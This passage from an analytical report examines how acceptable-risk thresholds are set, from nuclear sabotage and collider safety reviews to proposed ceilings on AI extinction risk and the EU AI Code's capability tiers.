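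The estimate of one burst in 10,000 years also holds only if nobody tampers with the control system, because an attacker who takes it over may be able to raise the pressure and keep the valve shut at the same time. An engineer can meet both standards and still have no estimate of how often the vessel will burst from all causes.

### The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula

The US Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had to divide its money among many possible targets and several kinds of hazard. A list of specified attackers doesn't show which site needs money most. Several of the department's methods used a formula instead:

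Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack in a given period, vulnerability is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year, half of all attacks would succeed, and a breach would kill 200 people, the risk is 0.001 × 0.5 × 200 = 0.1 deaths a year.

The formula is meant to measure bombs, floods and earthquakes in a common unit. It also lets intelligence analysts estimate the threat while engineers estimate the vulnerability. The water industry has a standard of this kind, AWWA J100-10, on which White, Burkhart and colleagues based a general model of risks to infrastructure.

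The approach works well for floods because strengthening a levee doesn't change where the rain falls. The National Research Council traces the approach to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. The threat is the flow of the river, the vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that methods based on the formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. Brown and Cox list objections from that paper and a later one: the formula omits correlations between its three terms, does not show the costs and benefits of different measures, and does not produce the best allocation of protective spending.

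Correlation between threat and vulnerability is enough to reverse a risk ranking. Suppose one site's guards are absent on half of all nights, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time when they are absent and 10% of the time when they are present. The site's average vulnerability is 50%, so it looks less dangerous than a second site with a constant vulnerability of 60% if the threat and consequence are the same. But an attacker who watches the first site and waits for an unguarded night will succeed 90% of the time.

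An analyst who knew about the watching could use 90% in the formula and get the right answer. Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox quote, defend the formula partly for this reason. They call expected harm "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the hazard is a terrorist or a storm. Brown and Cox reply that a terrorist acts on what he knows, which may differ from what the analyst knows and may include the analyst's own results.

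In 2010 the National Research Council largely agreed with the critics, concluding that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It judged the department's models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art. Analysts could in principle estimate how each term depends on the others and still multiply them, but the Council saw a harder problem in feedback, where a choice that changes one term leads someone to change another. It still recommended breaking risk down into the three terms, as long as analysts don't assume they can simply multiply them.

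The Council also objected to the precision of some results. In one demonstration with invented data for downtown Chicago, better protection raised a security index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the department's analysts called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. Nobody had shown whether expected deaths or losses would fall by that amount. If each index were accurate only to within 20%, their true order could be reversed.

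### When the attacker moves to another site

Because of feedback, the formula can lead to the wrong choice of defence. Suppose a group attacks one of two sites about once every ten years and always chooses the one where it is more likely to succeed. A successful attack would kill 100 people at site A or 120 at site B. At first, the group would succeed 80% of the time at A and 50% at B, so it chooses A. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 expected deaths a year for A and zero for B, because the group does not plan to attack B.

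The defender can afford to reduce an attacker's chances of success by a total of 60 percentage points. The table compares using all 60 points on A with using 40 on A and 20 on B.

| Defence | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Site attacked | Deaths a year if the target stays the same | Deaths a year after the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 80% | 50% | A | 8 | 8 |
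| Everything on A | 20% | 50% | B | 2 | 6 |
| Divided between A and B | 40% | 30% | A | 4 | 4 |

An analyst who keeps the original threat figures would spend everything on A and expect two deaths a year. But the group would switch to B, and the expected deaths would actually be six a year. Dividing the money would lead to fewer deaths, even though it looks worse on the original figures. If an attack on B would kill 200 people rather than 120, spending everything on A would raise expected deaths to ten a year, more than with no new spending.

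The attacker may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's example, an attack on one city has a 30% chance of success and an attack on another has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people in an undefended city, 100,000 in a city that received the whole defense budget, or 200,000 in either city if the budget were divided. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the second city would work, he will switch to the first city 40% of the time. Dividing the budget then saves an expected 576,000 lives, while concentrating on the second city, which seems best at first, saves 540,000.

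Cox and his colleagues recommended using models to calculate the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choosing the defence that leaves the least harm, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The table above does this for two sites. Such models still need an assumption about what the attacker wants. For example, a group that hated the owner of site A might attack it whatever the odds, in which case the defender would be right to spend everything on A. Brown and Cox suggest considering a range of possibilities for what the attacker knows and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case.

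Some attackers may give up instead of moving. The formula would then overstate the remaining risk, because stronger defences would reduce the threat as well as the vulnerability.

### How much risk remains

Models of an attacker's response can help a defender decide where to spend the next dollar, but neither they nor a design-basis threat shows whether the remaining risk is low enough. That risk depends on how often attackers of the kind specified in the design-basis threat appear, how often the defences fail against them, and how often someone stronger attacks.

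Suppose a nuclear plant would repel 95% of attacks by the specified attacker, and every successful attack would damage the core. If such an attack occurs once in 1,000 years at each plant, the yearly chance of core damage from sabotage is 1 in 20,000, half the goal of 1 in 10,000 that the advisory committee recommended for accidents. If it occurs once in 50 years, the chance with the same defences is 1 in 1,000, ten times the goal.

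A regulator can roughly estimate how often attacks would have to occur for sabotage to reach the accident goal. At 95% effectiveness, each plant would have to suffer such an attack once in 500 years, which in a country with 100 plants means one every five years on average. At that rate, the chance of 30 years without an attack would be about 1 in 400, so a regulator with such a record could reasonably conclude that attacks had been rarer. The record is weaker evidence about the next 30 years, because attackers can change their aims or acquire better weapons. The estimate also leaves out anyone stronger than the specified attacker.

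The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal would bring the two kinds of standard closer in one respect. Plants must now prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel, but under the new objective they would have to prevent any release of radiation that exceeds dose values in the reactor licensing rules. The Commission wants an objective that also suits new designs without a conventional core, and it expects existing plants to comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

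The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the change would permit attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The group has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security, but it is right that the new objective would tolerate some damage that the present one forbids. A shared dose limit permits the same severity for accidents and attacks. The risk would be the same only if attacks caused releases as rarely as accidents do, and the proposal sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

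## Setting a threshold for irreversible and global harm

A threshold that turns out to be too lax can't be corrected after a catastrophe that kills everyone. After an attack on a nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator can strengthen the design-basis threat and the operator can hire more guards.

### What changes when everyone is at risk

Many of the methods described so far depend on records of past events, such as floods and heavy snow. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no such record of it, and this is only weak evidence that it is unlikely. If 99 of 100 planets like Earth had been destroyed, people on the surviving one would see no past extinction in their history, just like people on a planet that was never in danger.

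Extinction also makes compensation impossible, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A chemical company, by contrast, can pay the neighbours it harms, and its insurer can raise the money from customers who had no accident. People also cannot avoid a global risk by moving away.

A threshold for irreversible and global harm has to define that harm carefully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and an AI system that destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the scattered survivors. The paper adds that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a stated period and assumptions. For example, a risk of 1 in a million a year is about 1 in 10,000 over a century.

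### Scaling a limit to eight billion deaths

One way to get a number is to extend an existing limit for large accidents. Carrying HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths along an F-N line with a slope of −1 gives a limit for eight billion deaths of

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10<sup>−12</sup> a year

The limit is 1.25 in a trillion per year, or once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. At a slope of −2, it would be 160 million times lower.

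Limits on individual risk would allow a much higher chance of extinction than the scaled limit does. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in a million, each person's risk from it would be no higher than the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, yet there would be 8,000 expected deaths a year. At the scaled limit there are 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as for a single chemical site with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people.

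HSE did not intend this use of its figure, which applies directly only to major industrial installations. In guidance on major hazard sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE also said that it did not enforce risk reduction where the concern was purely societal. HSE based the figure on the Canvey Island plants, and scaling it up ignores any difference between their benefits and those of the new activity. Scaling also treats eight billion deaths as 160 million times as bad as 50, which gives no weight to the people who would never be born.

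Nobody could confirm such a low risk by observation, so the evidence has to come from theory. Even ignoring the problem that only survivors can keep a record, it would take more than two trillion years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was within the limit.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists at Los Alamos faced such a question in the 1940s, when some of them wondered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that burned the whole atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analyzed the problem and concluded that this was unreasonable to expect. They gave no numerical probability, but they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work.

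A number appeared only in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project. He reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

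If Compton did say it, he thought a risk of about three in a million was the most that was acceptable to build the bomb during a world war. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so the expected loss was roughly 7,000 lives. The remark is poor evidence about the physics, but it is a rare case of a decision-maker stating a threshold for global catastrophe. Kent notes that it caused no controversy when it was published.

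### The collider safety reviews

In 1999 the question came up again over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar.

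Both groups had theoretical reasons to think such particles could not form. They also noted that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars have survived. Dar's group used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Busza's group used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

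Dar's group called its bound "safe and stringent" and said that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. There are 50 million ten-year runs in 500 million years, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one. Busza's group wrote in its first draft that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

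Kent's main criticism is that neither group considered the size of the loss. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from Busza's group amounts to 60,000. Kent argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever its scientific benefits. The leader of CERN's panel replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

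Kent also derived a limit from existing policy, by much the same method as the HSE calculation above. British rules on nuclear waste limited the risk of an event that would typically kill about five people to 1 in a million a year. Scaled to the world's population, this gives about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, around a thousand times stricter than the limit scaled from HSE's figure. Kent then included future lives, assuming that ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could occupy the Earth for another billion years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives instead of about 10<sup>10</sup>, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> a year.

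Kent is right that the bounds alone did not justify the reassurance. But a bound is only the highest risk consistent with the observations, and Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero. Kent also deliberately leaves aside the theoretical arguments, which Busza's group considered sufficient alone. The critique therefore concerns how the physicists judged an acceptable risk and does not establish that the collider was dangerous. Kent recommends that society agree on a risk limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

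For missions that would bring rocks back from Mars, scientific advisers have proposed a limit on the chance that an unsterilised Martian particle escapes on Earth. Like other limits on an early step in the causal chain, it does not specify how much harm would follow.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Theoretical arguments can produce extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> at an Oxford conference.

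Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such figures should not be taken at face value. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure.

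Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar's strangelet argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

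The collider reviews also erred by relying partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that people could not have observed any other outcome. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. They put the annual risk of catastrophe below 1 in a trillion, which would just meet the limit scaled from HSE's figure if their analysis were certainly sound. But if it had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 80 million to meet the limit, and that seems hard to justify.

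Ord and colleagues argue that if a report putting the risk close to zero is mistaken, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They also argue that an activity can still pass even though any argument for its safety might be flawed, because independent arguments are less likely to all be flawed. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100 million. The LHC's analysis of black holes used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Arguments about the same experiment are rarely fully independent, though, because they usually share some physics.

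The method is weakest where it needs the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the danger real, and in the strangelet case the corrected bound was lower than the original. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a claim of 1 in a trillion is unproven than for producing a replacement estimate.

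### Expected value, a fixed ceiling or precaution

People disagree about how to decide even when the probability is reliable. Some compare expected losses with expected benefits. Gowers (2026), for example, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

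The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose that delaying a technology by ten years would hold back medical advances that would have saved ten million lives. If only people alive today count, going ahead is acceptable at a total extinction risk of up to 1 in 800. If Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future lives also count, the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 10 billion. HSE also points out that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and it believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

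A fixed ceiling on risk applies whatever the benefits, so a developer can't justify a high risk by promising great wealth. But someone has to choose the number, and a ceiling that ignores benefits could block a technology that would reduce other extinction risks, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. HSE also notes that fixed limits can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases and so impose disproportionate costs.

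Some people would base the ceiling on natural risks. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for possible survivors, Kent puts the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent finds this test as unconvincing as other comparisons with background risk, because an unavoidable natural risk doesn't normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one.

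Under a precautionary approach, whoever wants to proceed bears the burden of proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) takes a similar position, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk does far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, so those who dismiss it need the stronger evidence.

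Taken literally, precaution could forbid almost anything, including precautions themselves, because someone can always imagine a disaster that would follow. Price thinks this objection is reasonable but has little force for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer more generally that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. A regulator could therefore reserve precaution for hazards with a plausible mechanism, although people will disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

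### Ceilings proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed the best-known ceiling on AI risk. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports Russell's argument that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's meltdown figure as 1 in a million and compares the extinction figure to the risk from an asteroid.

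Both meltdown figures are far stricter than the core damage goal of 1 in 10,000 a year that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers recommended. However, 1 in 10 million matches the lower of ONR's two figures for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. Russell makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown. At a slope of −1, that would be proportionate only if a meltdown killed at least 80 million people.

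Price suggests a looser limit, based on aviation. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" for AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. If each model release counted as a flight and developers released 100 such models a year, the limit would allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year.

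The table compares the yearly limits, assuming a population of eight billion.

| Limit | Chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's higher figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell's lower figure, also the asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| HSE's figure, scaled at a slope of −1 | 1.25 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Kent, counting people alive today | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.000008 |
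| Kent, counting future lives | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | Below 1 in a trillion |

These limits differ by a factor of 100 trillion, but some AI executives' risk estimates exceed all of them. Whitworth reports estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, Beth Barnes, who heads the AI testing organisation METR, says she expects most of the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth even a 1% risk to civilisation.

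Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds the acceptable risk vary. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a 10% risk spread over a century. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he puts the factor at 10 to 50 million. That fits a total risk of 10% to 50% divided by a yearly limit of 1 in 100 million, although the two are in different units.

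Russell wants developers to prove their systems meet the limit before release, as aircraft manufacturers do. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this requirement to a barrier across a track and says slowing down is the wrong way to think about the problem.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The executives' figures may be little more than guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that people use the term for outcomes ranging from the collapse of civilisation to extinction.

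Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of a large asteroid impact from the physics and from thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and its control. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

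A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the other would score better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, which a guess doesn't provide.

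Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real rate was about 1 in 100. NASA had no large statistical trial to settle the disagreement, but it still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison has limits, since the engineers knew the seals that failed and had evidence about how they behaved in the cold.

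Disagreement among forecasters matters less under a strict ceiling, because even the lower median is far above it. Spread over the years to 2100, that median of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times the looser of Russell's two figures. AI would meet that limit only if the forecasters had overestimated the risk by that factor. Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecasting record can't expose this kind of exaggeration, so the estimates don't prove that AI exceeds the ceiling. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, because developers can't currently show that they meet Russell's limit and regulators can't show that a developer exceeds it.

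Breakthrough Journal suggests examining the specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe instead of debating p(doom). It also rejects extinction as the standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be intolerable even if people survived. A regulator can follow this advice and still set a numerical limit for a harm less extreme than extinction. At a slope of −1, HSE's figure allows an accident that kills a million people once in 100 million years. Such accidents are far too rare to check the limit against historical records, but analysts can study the steps that lead to one, such as an attacker obtaining a pathogen, some of which have happened before.

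## Turning an AI harm threshold into something that can be checked

Nobody can test a new AI model for how many people it will kill, but before release a developer can measure how much computation was used to train it and what it can do. Either measurement can serve as a proxy for risk, though each leaves out part of the risk.

### Computation, capability and risk

More training computation tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Computation is the easiest of the three to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After about three years and four months, a developer would need only 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup>, so a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would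 miss the new model.

A computation threshold can also cover too many models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act. The experts who led its drafting assumed that the Act's rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years, and they want the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria based on capabilities.

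A capability test can show, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how many attackers will use the model or how well their targets defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues therefore use each kind of threshold for a different purpose.

| Threshold | Main advantage | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Easy to measure and forecast | Shows neither what the model can do nor how people will use it | Select models for closer scrutiny |
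| Capability | Testers can measure it more reliably than risk | Leaves out attackers, access and society's defences | Trigger extra safeguards or a pause |
| Risk | Limits the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable | Help set capability thresholds and inform decisions |

### From a risk threshold to a capability trigger

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company start with the harm and work back to a capability. The company first sets a risk threshold, which requires deciding what harm to count. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit the yearly business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit may need to cover the whole world, because people use these models everywhere. The company also needs to decide which causes of harm to include, and might count an attack by someone using the model but not the harm to workers whose jobs the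 model replaces.

Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle the level for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable frequency is 1 in a million a year under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, but 1 in 100 billion under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, which are 100,000 times stricter. Maritime regulators instead calculated how much benefit should justify each expected death, using airline revenues to measure benefit. That measure would undercount the benefits of AI, because scientific advances may bring the developer little revenue.

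The company then builds a risk model, a map of the steps by which a capability could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios, since a complete map is extremely difficult to make. Finally, the company looks for the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. Reaching that capability triggers extra safeguards, which must bring the risk back below the threshold. Records of near misses and small incidents can help the company identify this capability, as can testing how much the answer changes when an assumption changes.

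In a simplified example with invented figures, ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack. Each has a 10% chance of obtaining a pathogen, a 1% chance of then producing enough of it and a 10% chance of then releasing it effectively. Each group's chance of success is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 1,000. The company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to this yearly chance. If every group uses the model and it helps only with production, it reaches the threshold when it raises the chance of success at that step from 1% to 2%.

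| Assumption | Chance of successful production at which the model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ten groups, all using the model | 2% |
| Ten groups, half using the model | 3% |
| Twenty groups, all using the model | 1.5% |
| Ten groups, with safeguards that stop nine of them from getting help | 11% |

The same risk threshold therefore gives different capability thresholds as the world changes. If the number of groups doubles, a trigger of 2% allows twice the intended risk.

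Even a correct trigger may be hard to test. A trial would need about 2,300 people using the model and another 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. Companies will not ask thousands of people to produce a deadly pathogen, so testers have to use safer tasks and judge how well the results carry over to the real task.

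In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a capability threshold too strict. In the example, a model that raised the chance of successful production from 1% to 1.1% could contribute to a catastrophe but would add only a tenth of the permitted risk.

### Arguments for and against the proposal

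A company that sets its risk threshold in advance can't wait to see the estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A risk threshold also lets a regulator limit the harm without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date. The company can look for cheaper or better safeguards, as long as it stays within the limit.

The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. In the example above, the developer could study the effect on production but would have to guess the number of groups.

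A fixed threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of a biological attack, so that no assessor judges the total risk. This makes deliberate manipulation harder but doesn't remove a shared bias. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the product is one thirty-second of the true probability. A regulator would still have to check the individual figures or make its own estimate.

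Some critics compare AI to electricity, which has so many uses that its suppliers can't foresee or prevent all the harm. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law already deal with this problem by requiring more than a causal link for liability. A regulator could limit the threshold to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no company between the developer and the user could be held responsible. That seems to work well for a biological attack, but less well for many small frauds, which could add up to a large loss without any single large event.

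Because the estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold might only require the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. This is sensible while an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a company could notify its own board and then carry on. Koessler and colleagues also mention letting the regulator refuse permission, which would restrain the company more.

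Two years later, building the risk model was still difficult. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software people use with it. They also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Leaving a scenario out of the risk model effectively assigns it a probability of zero, so the capability threshold is set too high.

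Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI risk standards were written for systems with a narrow purpose, and that newer safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management. In the established process, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. A developer that chooses a capability threshold without first choosing a risk threshold skips that step. The review doesn't propose solutions, but it separates problems that need more research from those where experts agree on what to do and organisations haven't done it. The failure to list misuse scenarios seems to belong at least partly in the second group.

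### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The example set a limit on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, because a developer shouldn't be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

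The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is harder. It could be the world without AI, the world with competitors' current models, or the world with the models competitors are about to release.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 10 in 10,000 without AI. Two developers each have an unreleased model that would raise it to 30 in 10,000, and releasing both would raise it no further. Each developer expects the other to release, so each uses 30 in 10,000 as its baseline and reports no increase. Both release, and the risk triples. Each would have reported an increase of 20 in 10,000 if it had used the risk without AI as its baseline.

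The risk can also rise in small steps. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available, 15 releases could double the risk even if every developer stays within the limit.

Holding back a model may achieve little if a competitor will release an equivalent one anyway, but a rule that lets every developer use this argument doesn't limit total risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before a given date, avoids this. It will sometimes restrict a model whose withdrawal would prevent little harm because someone else has already released a similar one. The regulator can allow an explicit exception in those cases, which keeps the rise in total risk visible.

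### What the EU Code requires

Before putting a model on the market, companies that sign the EU Code must decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, each company sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. The definitions may also include the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

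Companies must use these tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain why its criteria keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. That at least requires the company to consider the hazards together, though the Code doesn't specify how to combine them.

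The company must add a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests have missed some of its abilities, or users get round the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. In the biological example, if tests might detect only half of the model's effect, the company should act when the results show a rise from 1% to 1.5%, rather than waiting for 2%.

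Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the European Commission accepts words as well as numbers. A company may describe a risk as "moderate", or as unlikely but with a high impact. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability for any severity of harm. Regulators can check whether a company has defined measurable tiers, explained them and followed them, but two companies could comply while accepting very different risks.

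If a company finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The rule is firm, but its strictness depends on how the company itself defines acceptable risk.

The Code also lets a company skip some steps, such as outside testing, for a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. Requiring the full assessment seems to prevent a long chain of models, each slightly riskier than the last, because a model that skipped steps could not serve as the next reference. An older model can qualify even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

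Another comparison uses a baseline that can move. The Code's security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But if a company publishes a very capable model for download, every weaker model becomes exempt, including some that previously needed protection.

### Harm definitions in US law

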